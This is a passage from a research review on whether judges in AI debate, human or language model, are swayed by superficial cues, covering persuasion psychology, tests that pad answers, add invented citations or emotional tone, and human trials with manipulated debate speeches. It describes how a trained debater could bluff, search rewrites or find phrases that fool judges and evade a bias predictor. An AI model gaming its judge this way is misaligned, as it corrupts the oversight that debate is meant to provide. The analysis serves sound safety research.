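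*Central and Peripheral Routes*, an advertising experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and David Schumann, found the same two interactions. The product was a razor, and the cue was whether celebrities endorsed it.

### Length

Petty and Cacioppo studied the effect of message length in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). Students read either three or nine arguments for comprehensive exams, and the arguments were either strong or weak. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exams. One weak argument was that testing graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination.

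Students whom the policy would not affect agreed more after nine arguments than after three, whatever their quality. Students whom it would affect agreed more after nine strong arguments than after three, but additional weak arguments lowered their agreement. So adding weak arguments can persuade a judge who uses length as a cue but lower another judge's agreement. *The paradox of argument strength*, by Obermaier and Koch, likewise reports four experiments on political and health topics in which weak arguments undermined the effect of strong ones. This suggests that people may average the strength of the arguments they hear instead of adding it up. A debater trained with a careful judge might then learn to leave out its weaker points.

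Not every study has found the result for length. In *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, researchers gave students a stake in the issue by letting them vote on the questions in their own final exam. The study found no significant main effect of either involvement or the number of arguments. But the arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, which may make this a poor test, since Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that additional arguments will increase or decrease persuasion among careful readers depending on how good the arguments are.

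A message with nine arguments also contains more information than one with three, so preferring it isn't always a mistake. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came closer to isolating the effect of length. All of their messages had three arguments, which averaged about 160 words each in the long versions and about 80 in the short ones. Both versions gave essentially the same information, and students in a pretest rated them as similarly strong.

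The researchers studied the effect of knowledge rather than relevance. In the first session, 120 students spent two minutes listing what they knew about preserving the environment and another two listing what they had done about it. The researchers divided them into three groups by the number of items they listed. One to two weeks later, each student read an interview in which a biology student argued against preservation. The next table shows the average opinions of the least and most knowledgeable groups after reading it, on a 15-point scale where higher numbers mean more agreement with the biology student.

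| Message | Low knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, long | 4.92 | 4.01 |
| Strong, short | 3.59 | 3.95 |
| Weak, long | 5.86 | 2.93 |
| Weak, short | 4.21 | 2.76 |

Longer wording increased agreement by about 1.5 points among the least knowledgeable students and by 0.1 among the most knowledgeable. Strong arguments increased agreement by about 1.1 points over weak ones among the most knowledgeable students. The least knowledgeable tended to agree more with the weak arguments, though this difference was not significant, and the long, weak message persuaded them most.

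The statistical evidence for this warning about judges who don't know the subject is weaker than the averages suggest. The overall test of whether length mattered more to some groups than to others was not significant (F = 1.84). The conclusion depends on comparisons that Wood and colleagues had planned within each group, which showed a significant effect of length only on the least knowledgeable. Each combination of group and message had only 8 to 14 students. The researchers also did not assign knowledge at random, and in a pretest people who knew more about the subject also cared more about it. Wood and colleagues did check whether the better-informed students were just harder to persuade in general, and found that students' knowledge of an unrelated topic did not predict how much they changed their minds.

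Students in all three groups rated the speaker as more expert when the message was long. So even the most knowledgeable students noticed the length, but it barely changed their opinion of the policy.

In a rare experiment with two sides, described by the Rotman School of Management, people imagined themselves as jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from the prosecution and from the defence. More prosecution arguments made the defendant seem more guilty, and more defence arguments made the defendant seem less guilty. This suggests that the effects of adding arguments on each side may partly cancel out, as in the toy model, where equal cues offset each other. But participants may also have been responding sensibly to the additional evidence.

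### When careful readers still follow the cue

In the experiments described so far, people who thought carefully seemed to rely on content instead of cues. Chaiken and Maheswaran found an exception in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994). Participants read a favourable description of an invented telephone answering machine, the XT-100. Some read that they were in a small group whose opinions would count heavily, and that the machine would be sold in their area. Others read that they were among many respondents, that individual opinions were unimportant and that the machine would be sold elsewhere. The description supposedly came from either *Consumer Reports*, a product-testing magazine, or a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture.

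People with little reason to care followed the source and ignored the arguments. People with more at stake followed the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak. In those cases the source had a small additional influence, but only if it pointed the same way as the arguments.

The ambiguous description produced a different result. The motivated readers thought about it carefully, but those who believed it came from *Consumer Reports* had more favourable thoughts about the machine than those who believed it came from Kmart. The source also influenced their opinions directly. Careful thought did not remove the source's influence, because the readers used the source to interpret the evidence.

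Some of this reliance on the source is reasonable. If a magazine's recommendations are right four times out of five, a mixed set of arguments is no reason to stop trusting it. But the readers seem to have counted the source twice, once as a reason to like the machine and again through its effect on how they read the arguments. Relying on a cue is also harder to defend when it is uninformative, such as a debater's unsupported claim to authority. Debate would help if the opponent could show that an ambiguous argument is clearly weak. If the opponent only adds another ambiguous argument, even a careful judge may still follow the cue.

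Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a similar experiment by Peter Darke and colleagues, in which students learned that 80% of their fellow students supported or opposed comprehensive exams. The figure came from a poll of either 10 or 1,000 people. Students whom the exams would affect gave more weight to the larger, more reliable poll, while the others treated the two polls alike. But the poll result also slanted the affected students' own thoughts towards the majority view, even though nobody had given them any arguments.

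In *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994), a credible source again influenced people's thoughts about an ambiguous message. The effect appeared in people the researchers had made sad and was weaker in happy people. In another experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood report, students read a balanced essay before discussing its topic with a partner whose opinion they knew. Students the researchers had prompted to think about getting along with people moved much closer to the partner's opinion than those prompted to think about accuracy, although both groups did the same amount of careful thinking.

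In Wood and colleagues' experiment, the most knowledgeable students changed their minds least, which could be because they spotted flaws or because they had more material for defending what they already believed. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, proposes that having a personal stake leads to unbiased thinking only in people who know little about the subject, and its two experiments found some support for this. An expert judge may therefore be less swayed by length but more attached to an existing opinion, which is the belief bias that Irving and colleagues worried about in 2018.

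A speaker's style can also directly reduce how carefully listeners think. Petty and colleagues report that rhetorical questions made uninvolved listeners think more about a message, but interfered with the thinking of those already paying attention. Rhetorical questions could therefore leave an attentive judge with less attention for content, as some cues do in the toy model.

### Confidence and fluency

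Confidence is an especially easy cue to give because a speaker can sound more confident without knowing anything more. It can also backfire. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had people evaluate witnesses who varied in how confident they were in their testimony. Confident witnesses were more credible at first. But an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and the less confident witness could end up more credible. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people judge how well a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's accuracy.

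Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* that this correction depends on people learning how accurate their advisers have been. When people learned this, they gave low ratings to confident advisers who were wrong. When the information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in buying the record of a more confident adviser. This matches the heuristic-systematic model's prediction that a cue can satisfy people enough that they don't check.

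Whether bluffing helps a debater therefore depends on how often someone exposes it. Suppose a confident tone raises a debater's chance of winning by 10 percentage points if nobody exposes the error behind it, and lowers it by 30 points if somebody does. Bluffing then helps on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%. In a debate, the opponent has a motive to expose the error, while in consultancy only the judge can do so, and the confident tone makes the judge less likely to try. But if the opponent cannot prove the error, as in the obfuscated arguments problem, the bluff still works.

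How easily people can take in a statement, known as its *fluency*, affects whether they believe it. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read on a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements to be true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones, even though the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. The usual explanation is that people mistake ease of reading for a sign that they have met the fact before.

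Repetition can also make a claim more believable. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, asked students to rate plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students' belief in repeated statements grew, whether true or false, while their belief in new statements did not. A debater who restates a claim in each round could therefore make a judge more likely to believe it without adding any support.

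Checking claims for accuracy can prevent repetition from making them more believable, but only for people who know enough about the subject. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, asked some people to judge the accuracy of statements when they first saw them. Repetition later had no effect on these people's belief in falsehoods that their own knowledge could contradict, but it still increased their belief in statements about which they knew nothing. This is good evidence for telling judges to assess claims as they read them, but doing so again helps least on subjects judges know little about, which are the ones where developers most want to use debate.

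### Convincing arguments and true ones

The experiments on argument quality share a serious limitation, because Petty and colleagues sorted their arguments into strong and weak by whether they had produced favourable thoughts in a pretest. O'Keefe objects that this makes the theory circular. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* quotes a further consequence of this objection. If strong arguments persuaded careful readers no more than weak ones, researchers would conclude that they had chosen the wrong arguments instead of rejecting the theory.

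The objection applies to the finding that careful readers prefer strong arguments, but not in the same way to the difference between careful and casual readers. A pretest cannot guarantee that strong arguments will lose most of their advantage when an exam is ten years away. Petty and Duane Wegener made a similar defence in a 1999 review, explaining that researchers vary argument quality to measure how closely people examine a message, not to find out what makes an argument cogent.

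This is a good defence of the theory, but it does not include the claim that would matter most for debate training, that people who examine the content closely reach the truth. An experiment can show the close examination without showing that it leads to the truth. Petty and Cacioppo accept this, writing that objective processing does not ensure that people find the truth, "only that the person is attempting to do so", and that opinions cannot be correct in any absolute sense.

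The independent assessment of Petty and Cacioppo's material found many more faults in the weak arguments than in the strong ones. O'Keefe criticizes the research but finds some reassurance in it, concluding that people are at least sometimes "more swayed by the force of the better argument". He adds that relying on an expert can be rational for someone who doesn't have the time or knowledge to examine the details.

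But "better" meant several things at once in these experiments. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* concludes that the earlier studies had confounded an argument's strength, or how probable the promised consequence is, with its valence, or how desirable that consequence would be. An argument that a new exam would double graduates' salaries has excellent valence but very little strength. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied the two separately and found that texts with strong-valence arguments were more persuasive. The desirability of a consequence is irrelevant to a judge deciding what is true.

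The strong arguments also contained cues. Wood and colleagues supported them with evidence from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, while one of the weak arguments relied on the opinion of a friend's father, who was on the board of a car company. A reader could tell the strong arguments from the weak ones by their sources, without considering whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Wood and colleagues suggest that this is why even the least knowledgeable students rated the strong messages as much more valid, at about 10.5 out of 15 compared with 6.4 for the weak ones. The strong messages still did not persuade these students more than the weak ones did.

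A bigger problem is that a strong argument in these experiments need not be true. Petty and Cacioppo say that researchers testing a theory can choose topics for which they can construct strong arguments, "even if that requires fabricating information". The Missouri students had no way of checking whether comprehensive exams had improved test scores elsewhere. Strong arguments left the students who expected to take the exam about 0.8 units more favourable than students who heard no message, compared with about 0.3 units for the less involved students. If the exams had not improved scores, the students who thought hardest would have been the most misled. This is the case in the toy model where a falsehood looks sound, so giving more weight to content makes the verdict worse. Careful thought protects a judge against a bad inference or an irrelevant anecdote, but the judge also needs some way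 to check the facts to guard against a false premise.

### Replication

Christopher Carpenter's *A Meta-Analysis of the ELM's Argument Quality × Processing Type Predictions* (2015) combined experiments that compared strong and weak arguments under conditions that encouraged or discouraged careful thought. On average, strong arguments had a larger advantage when people were thinking carefully, as Petty and Cacioppo predicted. But meta-analyses can't correct for every unpublished failure, and this one uses the same definition of a strong argument as the studies it combines. In an earlier review, *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff favoured a different explanation, based on Daniel Kahneman's theory that mental capacity is elastic, and found support for two of the predictions he drew from it.

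The best-known failure to replicate concerned *need for cognition*, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris reported that argument quality mattered more to people who scored high on this measure. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) repeated this experiment and nine others at 20 universities and with an online sample, and did not find this difference.

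Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017), in *Replicating and Fixing Failed Replications*, replied that the *Many Labs 3* procedure differed from the original in ways that earlier research suggested would hide the effect, such as using a much shorter message and an abbreviated questionnaire. They randomly assigned people to a similar procedure or to one closer to the original, and found the interaction only with the one closer to the original.

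This was a stronger answer than listing the differences after the fact, but it came from a single study by a team that included one of the theory's founders. Ebersole and colleagues repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017). With the improved procedure, they found that argument quality mattered more to people who enjoy thinking, but the effect was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had reported. They did not confirm that the *Many Labs 3* procedure was significantly worse. The effect is probably real but small, so choosing judges who enjoy thinking may do little to make their verdicts depend on content.

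## Tests that add superficial cues to texts read by language-model judges

A language model can judge the same two answers repeatedly without remembering its earlier verdicts, so researchers can test it for superficial preferences more directly than psychologists can test people. They record its verdict on a pair of answers, add a cue to one of them while trying to keep the content the same, and have the model judge the pair again. If the verdict changes, the cue may be the reason.

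### Separating a cue's effect from chance

The verdict may also change by chance, because many models give different outputs to the same prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent each original prompt twice. They defined the *excess* as the share of verdicts that changed when they added a cue minus the share that changed when they repeated the original prompt.

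In their worked example, a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance, and a cue would change 20 on its own. Chance reverses about 2 of those 20 changes and changes about 8 of the other 80 verdicts, so 26 differ from the original. Subtracting the 10 expected by chance leaves 16 instead of 20, so the measure understates a cue's effect on an erratic judge.

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran twelve tests on seven language-model judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026. Nine of the tests came from CALM, a benchmark that Ye and colleagues published in 2025. Every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore the order, length and authorship of the answers. In the tests of length and tone, both answers to a question were correct, but one was clearer. For example, one answer calculated the price of a pen in plain sentences, while the other rambled and ended with "the pen's a dollar,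 dude". Accuracy in these tests therefore measures how often a judge chose the clearer answer, which is easier than spotting a false one.

The effect of a cue also depends on which answer carries it. Padding the worse answer can mislead a judge that favors long answers, but it only reinforces the correct verdict of a judge that penalizes padding. Padding the better answer has the opposite effects. CALM padded the worse answer, so a judge that penalized padding looked unbiased. Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer as well, and also tested invented citations on both the better and the worse answer. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 each cue changed beyond chance.

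| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | GPT-4o (2024) | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Add an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Rewrite either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
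| Say that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Attribute the worse answer to a stronger model | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |

Order hardly affects the 2026 judges, but they are no less biased overall than GPT-4o. Across all twelve tests, the cues changed an average of 14.0 verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median 2026 judge.

One test changed the content instead of the presentation, replacing the better answer's reasoning with nonsense but keeping its correct result. The judge should then have switched to the other answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to switch in 35 of 100 cases beyond what chance would explain, GPT-4o in 1, and the 2026 judges in 2 to 10. Recent judges therefore take the reasoning into account. But the nonsense was blatant, with one solution dividing a price by a number of unicorn horns, and a debater trying to win would hide its errors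 better.

### Length

GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred longer answers. Padding the worse answer lowered the judge's accuracy from 86% to 72%, and padding the better one raised it to 95%. For the 2026 judges, padding the worse answer made almost no difference, but padding the better one lowered median accuracy from 97% to 85%. It is debatable whether penalizing the padding is a mistake, because it consisted of redundant sentences, which make an answer less clear.

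Judges from different companies can also respond differently to length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A judge unaffected by padding should have called each pair a tie. The paper's score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1.

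| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Preference for formatted text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Training with the Llama judge would reward a debater for padding its speeches, while training with the Claude judge would reward it for trimming them. The evidence for Claude's preference is weak, though, because a score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a margin of six verdicts.

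Another 25 pairs compared a complete answer with a version that Soumik had cut short. All five judges chose the longer answer, which was better, in 88% to 100% of cases. This shows that Claude and GPT-4o don't simply prefer short texts. It is much weaker evidence about the Llama and Gemini judges, which would have chosen the complete answer even if they had looked only at length. A text that breaks off is also easier to notice than one that omits an important objection.

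One remedy is to correct the scores afterwards. Soumik cites *length-controlled win rates*, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. This method estimates how strongly verdicts depend on the difference in length, then calculates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. Suppose a model wins 65% of its comparisons, and its extra length adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of winning. The log-odds of 65% are 0.62, so subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.12, which is a win rate of 53%.

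This correction makes it harder for a developer to climb a ranking by making a model wordier. But, like a cap on length, it can also penalise useful explanations. It would affect what a debater learns only if developers applied it to the reward during training, and even then the debater could still exploit any other cue.

### Claimed authority and popularity

For the citation test, Lukassen and colleagues had a language model invent a book, a web address or a quotation from a famous person to support each answer. Among the 2026 judges, median accuracy was 67% without citations. It rose to 89% when the worse answer had the citation and fell to 31% when the better answer had it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, tended to prefer answers with citations.

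The 2026 judges therefore avoided answers that appealed to false authority. This may have been sensible. One answer about the life of a bird came with a quotation from Nelson Mandela on leaving the nest, which would make a careful reader trust the answer less. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges were detecting fakes or avoiding sources in general. In debate training, a judge that avoids all sources would teach debaters to leave out genuine evidence.

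In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues had seven judges score single answers from 1 to 10 instead of comparing two. They added seven kinds of favourable or unfavourable cues to answers to 4,500 questions. The unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 to 0.94 points, depending on the judge. The favourable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24 points, even though this average left out two kinds that lowered scores instead.

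One small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, scored answers 0.38 points lower on average when they were labelled as the work of the outdated model GPT-2, while attributing them to GPT-4 made almost no difference. A note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered its score by 1.56 points. A note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about 0.46 points. If this asymmetry carries over to debate, a debater would gain more by discrediting its opponent than by praising itself, and in a proposer-critic debate the critic's only task is to discredit the answer.

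### Tone, confidence and polish

Tone had the largest effect in the October comparison. A language model rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful without changing their conclusions. When the better answer was rewritten this way, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30%. A cheerful tone left 56% of verdicts unchanged, while each of the other tones left 20% to 25% unchanged. Rewriting the worse answer had almost no effect.

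These figures probably overstate the effect of tone alone. The two answers differed mainly in clarity, and rewriting an answer to sound angry or fearful can also make it less clear. One angry answer to an arithmetic question included "Do I have to spell it out for you?" before the calculation. Lukassen and colleagues point out that separating the two effects would require rewrites that keep clarity constant.

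Neither they nor Xu and colleagues tested confidence separately. The closest evidence is on academic style. When Xu and colleagues added a few neutral, scholarly terms to an answer, Llama 3.1 8B raised its score by between 0.02 and 0.34 points, depending on the benchmark. A statement that someone had carefully revised and professionally refined the answer added about 0.8 points on average. This was the only favourable cue with a clear benefit, and any debater could make the same claim about any answer.

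Formatting can also make a text look more polished. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version (last column of the earlier table), and all of them except Llama preferred it by a wider margin than they preferred padding. Formatting can help a reader find the main point, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges and 53% for GPT-4o. Two people and 30 pairs are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap between the people and those four judges is large. A cap on length, such as the one in the 2026 DeepMind experiment, would not stop a debater from using formatting.

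Soumik reduced some of these errors by having the model judge each pair in both orders, score several criteria and reason step by step. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points on a standard benchmark, but did not significantly improve GPT-4o's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

### How judges represent these cues internally

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the numbers each layer passes to the next are called the *hidden state*. Xu and colleagues recorded the hidden states of three open models while the models judged each answer with and without a cue. Each kind of cue shifted the hidden state in a characteristic direction, and these directions became more distinct in later layers.

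To test whether the directions affect the score, the researchers changed the model's hidden state from h to h′ = h + αv, where v is the direction for one kind of cue and α is the strength of the change. Adding the direction while the model judged an unaltered answer made it score the answer as if the cue were there. Subtracting the direction while it judged an answer with the cue brought the score back close to its level without the cue. A random change of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had a third to a half of the effect of the matching direction, or somewhat more, so the cues seem to act in partly separate ways.

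Xu and colleagues conclude that these directions are sufficient to control the score, but not that cues influence it only through them. They also used the directions to predict when a judge would lower a score because of a cue. Given one answer whose score would fall and one whose score would not, their predictor ranked the two correctly 82% of the time on three benchmarks it had not been trained on. A language model that only read the text was correct 63% of the time.

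Developers could use such a predictor to flag doubtful verdicts during training. But Xu and colleagues built it from cues they had chosen in advance, and penalizing a debater for each flag could teach it to use cues that the predictor misses. They did not test the predictor on text a model had written to evade it.

### Why a small average effect is not a limit

Most of the largest effects in these tests come from cues that judges dislike, such as anger and invented citations, and a debater trained on verdicts would soon learn to avoid these. Cues that help a wrong answer are more worrying for debate training, but their average effects on the 2026 judges were small in the October comparison.

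But an average over ordinary texts is a poor guide to what a debater could find by searching. Suppose each random rewrite of a wrong answer has an independent 2% chance of winning over the judge. A debater that tries 16 rewrites and keeps the best, as in best-of-N selection, succeeds 28% of the time. With 100 rewrites, it succeeds 87% of the time. Training could go further, because it makes the debater more likely to reuse a phrase that worked on an earlier question. If one phrase in 1,000 fools the judge almost every time, a test of random phrases would find a negligible average bias, but a debater that discovered the phrase would use it constantly.

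The October results suggest that effects vary this much from text to text. In the tone test, differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in whether language-model judges changed their verdicts. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. When a rewrite changed one 2026 judge's verdict, it also changed another's 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. A second judge may therefore give little protection against a debater that has learned to fool the first. However, the shared changes may also come from rewrites that made an answer worse.

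A cue can also affect the reward without changing the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each verdict instead of writing text. In the tests of order, citations, claimed majorities and tone, the typical model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. If the reward is the judge's confidence, as in the training method of Arnesen and colleagues, each of these changes alters the reward and makes the debater's next update slightly better or worse.

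The cues mostly changed close decisions, apart from tone and citations on the better answer. They reversed 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. This is reassuring for easy questions, but developers want debate for hard ones, where more verdicts are likely to be close.

### Competing advocates in legal cases

Adding a cue by hand shows what a judge reacts to, but not how much the cue matters when two sides make real arguments. Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. In each case, at least one of the court's judges had dissented, so there was no agreed right answer. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Twenty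 judge set-ups, which varied in model size and amount of reasoning, then chose between arguments by two different advocates.

The advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so each should have won half the time if only the facts and the law mattered. The stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of cases on average, depending on the judge. The most persuasive advocate won 63% to 91% of cases against the least persuasive.

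A result close to 50% can mean that the judge is unable to tell the arguments apart. This seems to have been true of GPT-5 nano, a small model that was among the least affected by the choice of advocate when it used minimal reasoning. Swapping the order of the two arguments reversed 58% of its decisions, and when it read an argument for only one side, it abandoned its original view in 82% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, reversed 11% of its decisions when the order changed and abandoned its view in 7% to 11% of one-sided cases, which suggests that it had formed its own opinion of the cases.

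The one-sided trials resemble consultancy, and small changes in their format had large effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when it read the facts and an opposing argument. It did so in 55% of cases when the prompt also included its own earlier decision and presented the same argument as a user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A judge that hears two opposing advocates has no single user to agree with.

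They also tried to separate legal content from rhetorical form. They gave one copy of an advocate model a summary of the real lawyers' arguments and had it compete against a copy without the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of two advocates with four judges, so the content of the arguments had some effect, but its share of wins ranged only from 51% to 68%. The agreement across pairings is weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight used the same 15 cases and only one result was statistically significant on its own.

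Suttle and Lillis also compared American and Irish cases, assuming that language models know more American law. If the judges were responding to legal content, the choice of advocate should matter more in the American cases, where the judges could evaluate the arguments better. It did in 34 of 40 comparisons, although the difference between countries was significant in only 13. Suttle and Lillis conclude that content plays a role, but they can't say how large that role is compared with that of form.

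The number of arguments in a submission had opposite effects on different judges, much as length did in Soumik's experiment. The advocate who made more separate arguments won 55% to 59% of cases with the four Qwen judges, but only 43% to 45% with the two Gemini 3 Pro judges. The counts are uncertain, because a language model made them, and two research assistants who counted the arguments in 50 submissions agreed on the count for only one.

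Two law graduates also read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Like the language-model judges, both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate overall. The language-model judges also consistently rated GPT-4o the worst, but neither graduate did. Those judges may have been responding to something the graduates thought unimportant. The graduates may also have been an unreliable standard, since they agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, and guessing would have produced agreement on about 90. Because they were predicting persuasiveness, their ratings don't show which arguments were better supported.

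### Arguing against a model's own opinion

An argument can also score well on a list of good qualities without winning. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models for their opinions on 300 questions without a known answer, including moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 on which every model held the same opinion when the wording changed. The models then debated each other, sometimes defending their own opinion and sometimes the opposite, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

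All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own opinion. But when another model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments from these debates without knowing who had written them, it rated the arguments that went against their writer's own opinion as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the other side more.

Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may take more effort and lead to more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people. They doubt how far this comparison applies to language models. They also think the debate results support the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

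A simpler explanation for the wins is that the judge may often have already agreed with models defending their own opinions. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was defending it, so it probably had opinions of its own, and the debaters may have shared many of them. The two sets of ratings could also differ because they came from two different models, one of which read whole debates while the other read isolated arguments. Because the questions had no known answers, neither the wins nor the quality ratings show which side was closer to the truth.

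Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which the speakers took turns, and the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. Swapping the order of two finished answers hardly affected the 2026 judges in the October comparison, but those judges might still favour the second speaker in a debate. That speaker's advantage comes partly from having the last word, which swapping finished answers doesn't test.

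## Trials in which people judge AI debates

Researchers can add cues to a debate for human judges too, but a person who has judged one version can't judge another afresh, so researchers show different versions to different people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues ran such an experiment at Brown University and published it in October 2026 in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

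### The Brown University experiment

The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. One language model accused the real thief, Fiona, whose pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, and another accused an innocent colonel with large coat pockets. Each model retold the events, made its accusation and then rebutted the other's. Both models had the full story and were told not to invent facts, while the judges saw only the debate.

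Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways. In half of these debates they rewrote the speeches accusing the culprit, and in the other half those accusing the innocent suspect. This gave them 64 manipulated debates and 4 originals. They recruited people online, offered a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict, and analysed verdicts from 369 people, who each judged one debate. The table shows by how many percentage points each manipulation shifted verdicts towards the debater who used it.

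| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact as the standard for later evidence | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Wrote more and added a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
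| All four pooled | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The pooled effect was significant (p = 0.002), but no single manipulation had a significant effect. Fewer than 80 people judged each kind of manipulation, so the experiment can't show which works best.

The shift is half the difference between how often people chose a side when it used a manipulation and how often they chose it when its opponent did. People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a manipulation, 49.7% when the second speaker did, and 70.8% in the original debates. These figures suggest that only second speakers gained from manipulation, but the asymmetry could be due to chance, because only 72 people judged the original debates, which gives the 70.8% figure a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

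### How the design affects the result

Liu and colleagues tested every manipulated debate on six language models before showing it to people. They kept a debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect is therefore closer to the effect of best-of-N selection than to that of an arbitrary piece of jargon, which makes it more relevant to training. On the final debates, the six models chose the manipulated side in 75% of their verdicts, and people chose it in 59%. People's verdicts were about a third as far from an even split as the models' were, though the selection inflated the models' figure.

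The verbose speeches contained a second reason for the accusation, with its own facts from the story. Judges who found them more convincing may have been responding sensibly to the extra evidence, as in the older experiments that compared three arguments with nine. This makes the largest of the four estimates the least informative about superficial cues.

A more serious limitation is that the opponent never answered the manipulation. To isolate its effect, Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged from the original debate, so if one debater presented a false dilemma, the other could not point out a third possibility. Debate is supposed to work through such replies. After a talk in October 2024, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an audience member asked the researcher Julian Michael whether rewarding debaters for winning would also reward manipulation. Michael answered that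 "we have to rely on" the other debater to point it out, and added that judges could refuse to accept arguments made in bad faith. The Brown experiment gave the other debater no chance to do this and gave judges no instructions about bad-faith arguments.

Some evidence suggests that exposing a manipulation would help judges resist it. Liu and colleagues asked people after the verdict which side had seemed more biased. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who judged a manipulated debate. But people may be more likely to see bias in a side they have just rejected. They were also poor at detecting manipulation, since 55% of those who read a manipulated debate reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who read an original one.

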